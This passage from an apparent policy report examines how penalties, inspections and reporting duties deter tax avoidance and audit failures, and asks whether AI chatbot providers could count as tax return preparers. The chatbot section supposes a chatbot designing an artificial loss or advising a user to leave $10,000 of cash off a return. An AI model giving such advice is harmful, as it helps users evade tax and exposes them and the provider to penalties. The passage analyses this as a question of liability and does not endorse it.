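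The pandemic, staff shortages and a change in how the IRS picks preparers each explain part of the drop. The programme reached less than 2% of preparers in 2021. About 122,000 people filed at least 25 returns claiming the earned income tax credit that year, so such a preparer had roughly a one in 340 chance of a due diligence visit, down from about one in 150 in 2017.

Since 2019, examiners have proposed penalties after more than 90% of these visits. The IRS picks the preparers it most suspects, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten preparers break the rules. It does suggest that the IRS could visit many more preparers and still find offenders. After proposing a penalty, the IRS still has to assess and collect it, and GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) notes that two other oversight bodies have urged the agency to make this a priority.

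The IRS estimated that in 2021 the programme protected $226 million in revenue, while improper payments of the same credits came to $26.1 billion, more than 100 times as much. It also estimated that the programme returned $12 for every dollar spent, counting the protected revenue, the penalties its examiners proposed and the extra tax from client audits. The IRS does not track preparers over several years after contacting them, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

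The IRS also has limited power over who may prepare returns. According to GAO, about 519,000 of the 870,000 preparers registered for 2025 had no professional credential and were not in the IRS's voluntary training programme. The IRS tried to require tests and training, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that it lacked the authority. The IRS agreed to GAO's 2022 recommendation to complete a single strategy for all preparers but had not put one in place by December 2025, after staff cuts and a reorganisation.

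For tax years 2006 to 2009, 60% of returns from paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of returns people prepared themselves. That comparison is unfair to preparers if people with harder returns are more likely to hire one. Undercover visits avoid this problem because every preparer gets the same facts. GAO investigators visited 19 preparers in 2014, and the refunds the preparers calculated ranged from $52 too low to $3,718 too high.

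A more recent test had similar results. WICPA's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* (2026), from Wisconsin's accountancy institute, describes an investigation in which testers for the Center for Taxpayer Rights, a non-profit, posed as low-income customers in six states during the 2025 filing season. Preparers without credentials often made basic errors, inflated deductions and misapplied credits. GAO warns that its 19 visits do not represent all preparers. Neither test shows how the same preparers would behave if they expected an inspection.

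### KPMG's calculation

The trials involved small returns and frightened or careless preparers, but the best-documented case of abusive avoidance involved a large firm that calculated the penalty in advance.

In the late 1990s the accounting firm KPMG sold ready-made tax losses to wealthy Americans, who deducted far more than they had lost. US law required promoters to register tax shelters with the IRS. In May 1998 a KPMG tax partner, Gregg Ritchie, argued in a memo to a senior colleague that the firm should not register a product called OPIS, even assuming the law required it. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made the memo public in its 2003 report on the tax shelter industry.

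Ritchie estimated that an average sale would bring KPMG $360,000 in fees and expose it to a penalty of no more than $31,000. Even if the IRS had caught every sale, the firm would have kept more than 90% of its fees. He added that the IRS was doing little to enforce the registration rule and that KPMG would lose business if it registered its products, because rival firms did not register theirs. His memo contains all three reasons why a penalty can fail, and KPMG did not register OPIS.

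Congress raised the penalty in 2004. At today's top rate for a listed scheme, the promoter would owe $270,000 on a $360,000 fee, which is nearly nine times Ritchie's figure but still less than the fee. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the promoter also risked other penalties.

The real threat to KPMG was prosecution. In August 2005 the firm admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million, more than three and a half times the $128 million it had earned from the shelters. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it met conditions that included closing its tax practice for wealthy individuals and accepting an outside monitor. A criminal trial might have done the firm far more harm, since Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had collapsed after its indictment in 2002.

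Prosecutors did less well against individuals. In 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG partners and employees because the government had pressed the firm to stop paying their legal fees. In December 2008 a jury convicted two other defendants who had worked at KPMG and an outside lawyer.

The big accounting firms largely stopped selling mass-market shelters after this. The settlement probably contributed, but the IRS had also begun to list schemes, Congress had rewritten the penalties, and courts had rejected several well-known shelters. There is no comparison group to separate the effects of these causes.

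The trade did not end either. Other promoters later sold investors shares in land, along with a tax deduction for promising not to develop it, often at a greatly inflated value. The IRS listed these deals, known as syndicated conservation easements, in December 2016. Some clients of the big firms may have moved to these promoters, but it would be hard to tell from outside whether they had or whether the promoters had found new customers for a new scheme.

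### What inspections did to audits

Until 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another's work. After the Enron scandal, Congress gave this task to a public regulator, the PCAOB, which inspects the largest firms every year and small ones every three years. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) studied whether investors trusted audited accounts more after the change.

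Gipper and colleagues measured trust by how strongly share prices react to news about profits. If a company earns more than analysts forecast, its share price should rise, and it should rise further if investors believe the profit figure. They compared the surprise in each annual profit figure with the share's movement over the three days around the announcement. After inspections began, the reaction to a surprise of a given size grew by almost 20%, so a surprise that would once have moved a share by 1% moved it by nearly 1.2%.

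The PCAOB started inspecting different auditors at different times, which let Gipper and colleagues make comparisons. For large audit firms, they used foreign companies listed in the United States as the control group, since the first inspections did not cover those companies' auditors. For small firms, they compared auditors the PCAOB had already inspected with auditors still waiting for inspection, and found a similar increase.

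Many other rules changed after Enron, which is the main reason to doubt the result. Congress also required companies to strengthen their internal controls, for example. But the increase was larger among companies exempt from one of the main new rules on controls, and it was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which had the most trust to regain. The study still measures what investors believed and not what auditors did, and it does not compare the benefits of inspections with their cost.

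Other researchers have come closer to observing refusals. An auditor who doubts that a client will survive another year must say so in the audit report, which managers strongly dislike. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that barred its inspectors. In a 2016 paper, he found that the auditors open to inspection gave this warning more often and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and that their clients manipulated profits less. The main reason for caution is that countries that admit American inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways.

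Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 law. Judging by their inspection and review records, the firms that left had been of lower quality. Their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a company might fail. Inspections may have worked partly by driving out lenient firms instead of making them stricter, though the law's other costs could also have driven small firms away.

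When the lenient audit firms left, their clients had to move to stricter ones, because a US public company must have an auditor and only firms registered with the PCAOB may do the work. But a taxpayer whose preparer retires can hire anyone who has registered for an identification number, or file without a preparer.

### When shareholders sue less

Auditors also face lawsuits from shareholders who lost money on false accounts. A body representing the profession once estimated that litigation cost audit firms about 15% of their revenue. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) found that this threat weakened between 1996 and 2016, as shareholders brought fewer suits against auditors, courts dismissed more of them, and settlements shrank after a peak around 2000.

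Lawsuits against auditors may have become rarer because audits improved. To check, Honigsberg and colleagues looked only at companies that had to correct their published profits downwards by at least 10%. Even at these companies, shareholders became less likely to sue the auditor, especially after 2011.

In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled in *Janus* that investors could sue only those who had made a false statement, not those who had helped prepare it. The ruling changed the law more in regions where courts had been more willing to hold helpers responsible. Honigsberg and colleagues compared regions before and after the ruling and found strong evidence that it reduced auditors' liability. They found much less evidence that *Tellabs*, a 2007 ruling on how much proof shareholders need at the start of a case, had the same effect.

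The study measures the size of the litigation threat, not how auditors responded to it. Honigsberg and colleagues cite other research showing that litigation risk influences auditors, so one would expect laxer audits after 2011. But PCAOB inspectors were working throughout those years and would have pushed auditors to be stricter. Honigsberg and colleagues also stress that auditors still face regulators and state law, so total liability may not have fallen much.

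### When clients move on

If stricter preparers lost their dishonest clients to others, the IRS trials would overstate the benefit. Masken checked for this by following clients whose returns the model flagged in both years. Of these clients, 22% left preparers who improved after a visit, compared with 26% in the control group. After a warning letter, 27% left in both groups. Clients who had been pressing their preparers to cheat would presumably have left more often, so Masken concludes that the preparers were mainly responsible for the errors. This comparison is less reliable than the main trial because it covers only preparers who improved, and the IRS could not choose those at random.

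The IRS has also tried to persuade clients to leave suspect preparers. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance Through Outreach to Clients of Return Preparers* describes a trial with 77,692 returns from clients of 1,994 such preparers. The IRS wrote to some of these clients to say that their last return might contain errors and to suggest how to choose a better preparer.

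In the control group, 38.5% of clients changed preparer, filed for themselves or did not file at all. The letter raised this by 7.3 points, and about 4.6 points of the increase came from people who still filed. The share with a likely error fell by 7.3 points, and the average refund fell by $426. Refunds also fell by $200 among clients who had received no letter but used the same preparers. The Office gives the control group's error rate as 53.1%, but its other figures imply about 60%, so the differences between the groups are safer to use than the levels.

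Getting clients to leave a bad preparer can therefore improve compliance if they aren't looking for another one like it. The people in this trial mostly wanted a correct return, or at least no trouble with the IRS. A client shopping for an artificial loss wants an incorrect return, so a letter advising that client to look elsewhere would achieve little.

A newer trial should provide more evidence on displacement. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Reducing filing errors via outreach to tax preparers and clients* (2025) describes a plan for the IRS to write to 80%, 40% or none of each suspect preparer's eligible clients. The researchers planned to follow every client in the 2025 filing season, whichever preparer the client used, and record who changed preparer, filed alone or stopped filing. The same office's *Reducing filing errors via outreach and education to tax preparers* (2025) describes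 a companion trial of webinars, letters and phone calls.

Britain's enablers' penalty shows why it is difficult to judge a rule by how often the authorities use it. The penalty covers arrangements made since November 2017, but HMRC has to defeat an arrangement before it can charge anyone, which can take years. HMRC would therefore have charged few penalties in the early years even if many advisers were breaking the rules.

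The number of penalties HMRC charges is hard to interpret without knowing how many people sell abusive schemes and where they are. Suppose HMRC penalised five enablers over several years. If most advisers had abandoned abusive schemes and only six people still sold them, five penalties would be an excellent record. If 500 people sold them, each would have had a 1% chance of being caught, and a penalty equal to the fee would deter hardly anyone. If promoters abroad had replaced the 500, HMRC might have deterred every British adviser and collected no more tax.

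To tell these cases apart, HMRC would have to publish how many arrangements it defeated, how many people had helped with each, and how many of those people it considered for a penalty. It would also need to know what the users of a defeated scheme did next, which it could learn from their later tax returns.

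## Whether reporting duties expose or deter misconduct

Counts of reports are as hard to interpret as counts of penalties. A reporting duty exposes misconduct if the authority hears about it and acts in time, and deters misconduct if people drop a plan because they expect it to be reported. Exposed schemes add to the count and deterred ones don't, so a low count could mean that the rule works very well or that everyone ignores it.

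The evidence also differs between duties to disclose schemes and duties to report clients. A disclosed scheme may turn out to be lawful, and the client normally knows about the disclosure. An adviser or bank that reports a client is accusing that client, often in secret.

### Britain's falling disclosures

In its early years, DOTAS, the British disclosure regime, exposed many tax avoidance schemes, but promoters seemed able to replace them. The National Audit Office found in 2012 that promoters had disclosed more than 2,000 schemes to HMRC since 2004, and that the government had changed tax law about 90 times to block avoidance. The office also found no evidence that people were using fewer schemes, and HMRC had about 41,000 open cases involving marketed avoidance by individuals and small businesses.

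In the year to September 2013, promoters reported fewer schemes than in any earlier year of the regime, according to International Tax Review's *Number of UK tax planning schemes drops to record low*. HMRC could reasonably take some credit, but the number also falls when promoters fail to disclose schemes. They had a stronger reason not to disclose from 2014, when Parliament let HMRC demand the disputed tax up front from people who had used a disclosed scheme. Clients then wanted to avoid schemes with a reference number.

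Tax Policy Associates, a British non-profit that investigates avoidance schemes, has concluded that every scheme it looked at should have been disclosed under DOTAS. Schemes can therefore be on sale without appearing in the official count, but the finding doesn't measure how common this is across the market, because the group picks schemes that already look bad. Whether a scheme must be disclosed can also be disputed. HMRC decided that Property118 should have disclosed a scheme it sold to landlords. A tribunal sided with the firm in October 2025, though Tax Policy Associates thinks the ruling is vulnerable to an appeal.

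Estimates of how many people use schemes avoid this problem, because they don't depend on promoters coming forward. ICAEW's *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary* reports a steady decline from a record high in 2017–18 to about 31,000 individuals and 1,000 employers in 2020–21. Most of the market by then consisted of "disguised remuneration", in which workers are paid in a form that supposedly isn't taxable, such as a loan that nobody expects them to repay. Parliament imposed a charge on many of those loans in 2019, which probably deterred some users regardless of any effect DOTAS had.

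The amount of tax lost is even more uncertain. HMRC calls its method for estimating losses from schemes sold to individuals "experimental". Even its estimate of all unpaid tax changes considerably after publication. According to ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), HMRC first put the gap for 2023–24 at 5.3% of the tax due and revised it to 6% a year later. That revision was larger than the rise to 6.4% the following year, so we can infer very little from a small change in the much smaller avoidance component.

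Some of the lost tax may also have been reclassified from avoidance to evasion. Tax Policy Associates thinks many of the schemes it has seen were closer to evasion than avoidance. If HMRC comes to agree and counts them as evasion, the avoidance figure will fall without any gain to the Treasury.

### The land deals the IRS listed

The United States provides a clearer test because the IRS named a particular scheme, the syndicated conservation easement, and then counted the deals. In these deals, a partnership gives up the right to develop its land and passes an inflated charitable deduction on to its investors. The IRS's December 2016 listing covered deals that promised a deduction of at least 2.5 times the investment. At the top tax rate of 39.6% then, a deduction at that threshold saved an investor 99 cents per dollar invested, almost enough to recover the investment.

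Rettig (2020), in *IRS Data Show Increase in Conservation Easement Transactions*, gave the Senate the resulting figures in his capacity as IRS commissioner.

| Tax year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships that donated easements | 169 | 249 | 244 | 296 |
| Deductions claimed | Not given | $6.0 billion | $6.8 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Individual investors | Not given | 12,000 | 14,000 | 16,900 |
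| Appraisers who valued the land | 13 | 23 | 29 | 34 |

Investors had made nearly all of the 2016 deals before the IRS listed them. The number of partnerships grew by almost half in 2016 and then fell by 2% in 2017, so the listing may have caused a pause. But the deductions kept growing, and rose by 35% in 2018.

Syndicated conservation easement deals were very profitable for investors. On the forms that investors filed in 2019, the average deduction was 4.31 times the investment. At that ratio, someone who invested $100,000 would deduct $431,000 and, at the 2018 top rate of 37%, save about $159,000 in tax. The promoters also prepared for audits by setting money aside for legal defence, which made investors less willing to accept the IRS's early settlement offers, according to Financial Planning's *A syndicated conservation easement update*.

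The listing worked much better as a way of finding people. In 2017 the IRS received disclosures from 1,532 advisers. It learned that only 34 appraisers had valued the land in all 296 of the 2018 deals, which gave it a short list of people to pursue. According to Financial Planning, the IRS has challenged $21 billion in deductions claimed by 28,000 investors. The three years in the table total $22 billion, so the agency seems to have pursued nearly all of the trade.

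Figures in the same letter show how the count of disclosures can mislead. Investors and partnerships filed 39,619 forms in 2017 and 15,499 in 2018, but the 2017 forms covered several past years, while the 2018 forms covered only one year, when the deductions went up.

The easement listing was also among those courts set aside on procedural grounds. CLA's *Tax Court nullifies conservation easement penalty notice* describes the 2022 ruling. At the end of that year, Congress limited the profit by denying most deductions of more than 2.5 times what an investor had put in. The IRS's *Syndicated Conservation Easement Transactions as Listed Transactions* (2024) then restored the listing as a regulation.

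Nobody knows how fast the market would have grown without the listing, so it may have had some deterrent effect that doesn't show up in the figures. But the figures do rule out the stronger hope that investors would leave the market once they had to tell the IRS what they were doing.

### Europe's 79,000 reports

DAC6, the EU's disclosure directive, relies on hallmarks to identify reportable arrangements, which has led to a very large number of reports. The European Commission's *Council Directive on administrative cooperation in the field of taxation (recast)* (2026), a proposal published with an impact assessment, gives a total of 79,274 reports on more than 60,000 arrangements since reporting began in 2020.

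Many of the reports are of little use. Reports cite the hallmark for standardised documents 33,785 times and the one for confidentiality clauses 19,256 times, and tax authorities told the Commission that the confidentiality reports were often precautionary. An adviser who isn't sure whether an ordinary secrecy clause counts files a report anyway. The hallmark for a fee that depends on the tax saved, which is probably a better sign of a marketed scheme, appears only 704 times. Four countries that receive three-quarters of all reports said that this whole group of general hallmarks added little.

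The test of whether a tax advantage is one of the main benefits was meant to limit the number of reports, but it has not filtered out many. Some 77% of reports cite a hallmark to which it applies. The Commission also found that countries interpret the test differently. When a report reaches another country, that country's computers can match it to a known taxpayer only 57% of the time, so officials have to match the rest by hand.

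The benefits of DAC6 are harder to find. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) estimates that the wider system of exchanging tax information brings in €6.8 billion a year. It attributes all of that to parts of the system other than DAC6, such as the exchange of bank account data and large companies' country-by-country reports. DAC6 may still be useful, because it is meant to warn governments about loopholes and help inspectors choose whom to audit, and most governments do not track what they gain from either. But after five years of reporting, a regulator would have no figure to show that it pays for itself.

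The costs are easier to estimate. The European Commission puts them at about €5,000 per report for smaller companies and €300 million a year for some 3,000 large groups. In June 2026 it proposed to delete the general hallmarks, exempt most groups that are subject to the new 15% minimum tax, and give advisers 90 days to report instead of 30. The 90 days would start only when someone takes the first concrete step to put the arrangement into effect. Advisers would probably write better reports, but tax authorities would learn of marketed schemes later than they do now. The Irish government, which holds the presidency of the EU Council, hoped to finish negotiations by the end of 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation*.

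### Hiding in the pile

The American tax scholar Joshua Blank had described this problem years earlier in *Overcoming Overdisclosure* (2009). Congress had raised the penalties for failing to disclose tax shelters, and Blank argued that people would respond by disclosing too much. Some do so out of caution. An extra form takes an accountant a few hours and a missing one may cost $50,000 or more, so they file for transactions that nobody at the IRS would object to. The American form has a box for "protective" disclosures, for people who don't think they need to file but want to be safe.

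Other taxpayers over-disclose for a worse reason. Someone with an abusive deal can describe it in bland terms among many harmless ones. This avoids the penalty for not reporting, and an overworked inspector may still never notice the deal. On Blank's account, the cautious taxpayers' disclosures also help hide the abusive deals.

The European figures are good evidence for the first half of his argument. The second half is much harder to prove, since a researcher would have to know which of the disclosed arrangements were abusive and then show that someone meant to hide them among the others. The worst arrangements may also never have been reported. The Commission's evaluation mentions under-reporting as well as over-reporting, and both can occur when the total is high.

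Over-disclosure is less of a problem when the authority names a scheme, as the IRS did with the easements, because an adviser can usually tell whether a deal matches the description. Even then, about four in ten of the forms that investors filed in 2018 left out the deduction, the investment or both. A list of named schemes also doesn't cover new ones. To learn about those, an authority needs vaguer descriptions, and it will receive many reports it doesn't want.

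### Did companies pay more tax?

Two studies of DAC6 look past the reports to what taxpayers did, and both are more encouraging than the Commission's evaluation.

*Third-party reporting and cross-border tax planning* (2024), published in Contemporary Accounting Research, compared companies affected by the directive with others, before and after it took effect. The affected companies moved less profit between countries and reported higher effective tax rates, meaning that they paid a larger share of their profits in tax. The reduction in profit shifting was larger in countries with higher penalties for not reporting, and in countries that had not extended lawyers' privilege to exempt other advisers. The EU introduced other rules against corporate tax avoidance in the same years, which could explain a general rise in tax rates. But it is less obvious why those rules would have had more effect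 in the countries where advisers had the strongest reasons to report.

Companies may have dropped lawful planning as well as abusive schemes, and researchers can't tell the two apart from effective tax rates. A tax authority may not mind, but a company that gave up an arrangement the courts would have upheld paid more tax than it had to.

Casi, Mardan and Muddasani (2022), in *So close and yet so far*, studied bank deposits held abroad, a rough indicator of offshore evasion. These deposits fell in EU countries with strong enforcement, measured by the size of the fines for misreporting, but some of the money went to countries where advisers and banks had few reporting duties. Part of the apparent deterrence was therefore displacement, and looking only at the strict countries would overstate the rule's success.

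Together with the easement figures, these studies suggest that disclosure deters when the reporter faces a serious penalty and the client's gain is modest. A multinational that saves a few percentage points of tax may decide the savings aren't worth the scrutiny. But the easement investors were offered tax savings larger than the amount they paid for the deal.

### How often auditors report their clients

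Reports about clients are much rarer when the person who must make them works for the client. Under section 10A, an auditor of a US public company must go to the SEC if the board fails to deal with a serious illegal act. In 2003 the GAO found that the SEC had received 29 such reports since the start of 1996. The figure is old because the SEC doesn't routinely publish a count. Between January 1997 and June 2002, the GAO counted 919 announcements by companies that they were correcting their accounts because of irregularities.

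Some of those irregularities were not crimes, and many boards would have acted once the auditor complained, so no report was due in those cases. The threat of a report might therefore have led many boards to fix problems privately. It might also have had no effect, because the duty begins only when an auditor concludes that something illegal has probably happened, and an auditor who wants to keep the client can avoid reaching that conclusion. The count is consistent with both possibilities.

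*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traced who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding the cases that the company itself revealed, auditors exposed about 10%, employees 17%, the news media 13%, industry regulators such as the aviation and energy authorities 13%, and the SEC 7%.

Auditors did worse than reporters, although they had access to the books and a legal duty to examine them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales attribute the pattern largely to each group's access to information and what it stood to gain. Employees know a lot but usually suffer for speaking up. In health care, employees who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the cases there, compared with 14% in other industries. This large gap may exaggerate the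 effect of rewards, because health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

The study covers frauds that came to light, and auditors may have prevented others by refusing to sign false accounts. Most of its cases also predate the PCAOB's inspections, but there is little sign of a large change in a more recent survey. In 2023 the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, surveyed its members about cases they had investigated around the world. External auditors had detected 3% of them and tip-offs 43%. Many of the cases were thefts by staff that were too small for an auditor to notice, so the 3% is not a fair measure of auditors' performance, but it is a reason not to expect them to find most wrongdoing.

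Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. They compared other companies with former clients of Arthur Andersen, which had to hire new auditors when the firm collapsed in 2002. The new auditors had good reason to look closely at accounts they hadn't approved themselves. Since they worked from the same kind of records as the old auditors, the finding suggests a problem with incentives as well as skill.

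### Millions of suspicious activity reports

Banks have the opposite problem. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. That is roughly three times the 1.5 million Gadinis cited.

Estimates of how much the authorities use these reports depend on how use is measured. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had filed more than 640,000 reports the year before. At the median bank, law enforcement had followed up on about 4% of them. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that European authorities further investigated about one report in ten, a share that had barely changed in a decade.

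Yet the IRS's criminal investigators say that the main suspect appeared in a report filed under the anti-money-laundering laws in almost nine out of ten cases they recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. This figure includes the automatic reports that banks make of cash transactions above $10,000, so it overstates the role of reports based on suspicion.

Both findings can be true. If investigators bring 1,000 cases a year, and 900 of the suspects appear in five suspicious activity reports each, then nine in ten cases involve a report, but the cases use only 4,500 of the 4.6 million reports, or about one in a thousand. Investigators use the reports mainly as an archive to search after they become interested in someone. That is useful, but defenders of the duty usually claim a different benefit, that a bank's suspicion starts an investigation that otherwise would not have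 happened.

Lawyers and accountants file a very small share of the reports, even in Britain, where the duty to file covers them. In 2017–18 British accountants and tax advisers filed 5,140 of 463,938 reports, or 1.1%, and independent legal professionals filed 2,660, or 0.6%. Banks filed 80%. The British total grew to about 860,000 in 2022–23.

A bank monitors millions of payments by computer while an accountant sees a few dozen clients, so the 1.1% does not prove that accountants ignore misconduct. But Britain has about 85,000 tax advice firms, and even if no firm filed more than once, fewer than one in 16 would have filed a report in a year. That looks low given how common unreported income is. Some clients will have corrected their returns after a conversation with their adviser, as the profession would hope, but no statistic records these corrections.

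### Takáts's crying wolf model

The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007) why more reports can leave the authorities knowing less. In his model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions and has some idea how suspicious each one is. The authorities can't see the transactions and rely on the bank's reports to choose what to investigate.

The bank pays to prepare each report, and it pays a fine if it doesn't report a transaction that later proves to be laundering. So it files a report whenever the chance of laundering, multiplied by the fine, is greater than the cost of the report. If a report costs $50 and the fine is $500, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 10% chance of being laundering. If the fine rises to $5,000, it reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance.

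The authority has a limited number of investigators and can't easily tell which reports reflect real concern, because a bank that files to protect itself will call everything suspicious. When the bank reports weak suspicions along with strong ones, the investigators spend most of their time on the weak ones.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 unusual transactions. The chance of laundering is 40% for 100 of them, 5% for another 900, and 0.1% for the remaining 9,000, so we would expect 94 cases of laundering. Each report costs $50, and the authority can investigate 100 reports, chosen at random.

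| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if the chance exceeds | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Cases the authority finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $500 | 10% | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| $5,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 85 | 8 or 9 |
| $100,000 | 0.05% | 10,000 | 94 | 1 |

If the fine for failing to report is too low, the bank reports nothing. From $500 upwards, each increase leads the bank to report more of the real cases, but the authority catches fewer of them. At $100,000 the bank reports every transaction, so the authority does no better than if it had chosen transactions at random. The bank also has no reason to examine its customers carefully, since it will report them whatever it finds.

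Takáts proposes lowering the fines and charging banks for each report. In the example, a charge of $450 would raise the cost of a report to $500. With a fine of $5,000, the bank would go back to reporting only the 100 transactions with a 40% chance, and the authority would again find 40 cases.

He cited evidence from the United States, where banks filed more reports as fines rose while prosecutions for money laundering declined. This fits the model, but American investigators were also shifting their attention to terrorism then, and that alone could have reduced prosecutions.

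The assumption that investigators can't sort the reports is also less realistic than it used to be, because banks write an account of what they saw and software can compare a new report with millions of old ones. If a computer could rank the 10,000 reports perfectly, the authority would do just as well with the $100,000 fine as with the $500 one. Outsiders can't easily tell how close authorities are to perfect ranking, but the low rates of follow-up don't suggest they are very close.

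Large fines do not always produce too many reports. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after admitting that it had left some $18 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years. Takáts's threshold applies only to transactions a bank has examined, and TD Bank had saved money by not examining these. A lower fine would have given such a bank even less reason to do so.

Regulators have recently chosen to discourage the least useful reports rather than change the fines. The EU, for example, has proposed deleting the general hallmarks. In October 2025 American regulators told banks they do not have to document every decision not to file, which removes one reason to file when in doubt.

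The table also assumes a fixed amount of laundering. If criminals avoid a bank that reports everything, a high fine might reduce laundering even while it makes the reports useless as leads. The studies of DAC6 found something similar. Behaviour changed most in the countries with the highest penalties, although officials complained that they couldn't use many of the reports. Deterrence is less likely to work on clients who know how rarely anyone reads the reports.

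## Whether an AI provider counts as a tax adviser or resembles an auditor

Every duty described so far falls on a person or firm the law already defines, such as a return preparer, an auditor or a bank. Lawmakers did not have chatbots in mind when they wrote those definitions, but in 1985 the IRS decided that a company selling tax software could be a return preparer and so face some of the same penalties as an accountant.

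### A tax program for 1983

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985) is a revenue ruling, a formal statement of how the agency applies the law to a given set of facts. It concerns a company that sells a program for completing the main individual tax return. The program explains what counts as income and what the customer can deduct. The customer enters figures, and the program works out which deductions and credits apply and prints every line of the return. Customers don't need to know any tax law, and nobody at the company sees the result.

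The company had not updated the program for a 1982 change in the law, and a customer's return understated the tax. Congress had required a business claiming an investment credit on new equipment to reduce the cost it could write off by half of the credit. A $1,000 credit, for example, reduced the write-off by $500.

The IRS held that the company had prepared the return, whether or not employees had reviewed it or entered any of the figures. The company counted as the preparer because it had put "substantive tax instructions" into the program, since the program applied the law on investment credits to the customer's facts. That went beyond typing and copying, which the law exempts.

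The company could therefore owe a penalty if it negligently or intentionally disregarded the rules. In deciding, the IRS would consider the nature, size and frequency of the errors and how the company ran its business. The company could also face criminal charges for unlawfully disclosing customers' information.

But the IRS excused the company from penalties for failing to sign the return, give the customer a copy, add its identifying number or keep records. It reasoned that the company had "no involvement with the actual preparation of the return". This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the finding that the company was the preparer, but the result is sensible because the company could not reasonably sign returns it never saw.

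The ruling also concerns a mistake in the program that would have affected every customer with similar equipment. It does not address whether the company should notice that a particular customer is lying.

### The current American definition

The Treasury rewrote the definition of a return preparer in December 2008. Tax Notes' *Sec. 301.7701-15 Tax return preparer* reproduces the current text, which keeps the rule that the 1985 ruling relied on. Someone who gives a taxpayer enough information and advice to make completing the return "largely a mechanical or clerical matter" is a preparer, even if they enter nothing on it. A newer regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Tax return preparer* (2025), still refers to this definition.

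The regulation does not mention the ruling, but the legal basis for the ruling's reasoning has not changed. A court could still disagree, because a revenue ruling is only the IRS's reading of the law.

The preparer penalty has changed more than the definition of a preparer. It now applies only if the person knew, or should have known, of a poorly supported position. According to the IRS's *Tax Return Preparer Penalties Under Sections 6694 and 6695* (2008), the agency looks for the one individual in a firm who was primarily responsible for each position.

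When an ordinary tax program makes an error, somebody at the company wrote or approved the rule that produced it. A chatbot composes a new answer to each question, so perhaps no employee decided what it would say about an artificial loss. A provider could argue that nobody there knew of the position. The IRS might reply that the provider should have known if its own tests had shown the model recommending such losses.

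For abusive avoidance, the timing of the advice is probably a bigger obstacle. An adviser who does not sign the return is a preparer only for advice about events that have already happened. In one of the regulation's examples, a lawyer who advises a company on a proposed transaction, and gives no further advice after the company goes ahead, is not a preparer.

So if the owner asks a chatbot to design the $80 loss before anyone sets up a trust, that advice does not make the provider a preparer. If the owner returns the next spring to ask how to report the loss, that advice could count. The regulation does include early advice given mainly to avoid becoming a preparer, but a chatbot would rarely give advice for that reason. A human planner who falls outside the definition may still be a promoter or have to disclose the scheme, but those rules mostly apply to people who sell a plan or earn a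 substantial fee from it.

Advice on small amounts doesn't count either. Someone who does not sign the return is not a preparer if the entries they advised on total less than $10,000, or less than both $400,000 and 20% of the adjusted gross income on an individual's return. Suppose a chatbot tells the owner to leave $10,000 in cash off a return that shows $200,000 in adjusted gross income. The cash is only 5% of that income, so the advice would not make the provider a preparer, though helping someone hide income can be a crime under other laws.

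### When a chatbot company is paid

A preparer must also work "for compensation", which the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 86-55* (1986) interpreted broadly. A used-car dealer filled in tax returns for buyers who put their refunds towards the price of a car. The dealer charged nothing extra, but the IRS held that the price of the car included payment for the return. It relied on a case in which a man had charged for a company's return and prepared a shareholder's personal return as part of a "package deal".

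A $20-a-month chatbot subscription that covers tax along with many other subjects also looks like a package deal. The provider could answer that the dealer advertised tax help and completed or reviewed the returns, whereas its subscribers buy a general tool and most may never ask about tax. This argument would be much weaker for a provider that advertised its subscription as a way to do your taxes.

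Free chatbots are probably outside the definition. The regulation excludes anyone who prepares a return with "no explicit or implicit agreement for compensation", even if they receive a small favour in exchange. A provider might earn money from advertisements or use conversations to improve its models, and the IRS could call that implicit compensation. But one conversation may be worth only a few cents to the provider.

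The same answer could therefore make the provider a preparer if given to a subscriber but not if given to someone using the free version.

### Australia's line between software and advice

Australian law requires anyone who provides a "tax agent service" for a fee or other reward to register. The term covers working out or advising on another person's tax, or representing them to the tax office, if the client can reasonably be expected to rely on the service. The law has no special provisions for software companies, and the Tax Practitioners Board's *Digital service providers and the Tax Agent Services Act 2009* (2015) explains how the regulator applies it to them. As in the American ruling, the fee can be part of a bundle.

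A company that sells a standard accounting package does not have to register, even if the package calculates tax and sends returns. The Board sees the package as a tool that helps customers meet their own obligations. But the software must show customers the data before sending it, let them check and confirm it, and keep evidence that they did.

The company will probably need to register if it customises software to deliver a specific tax outcome for a client. The same is likely if it interprets tax law for a client's particular circumstances, through a help desk or in a written answer, and the client can reasonably rely on that advice.

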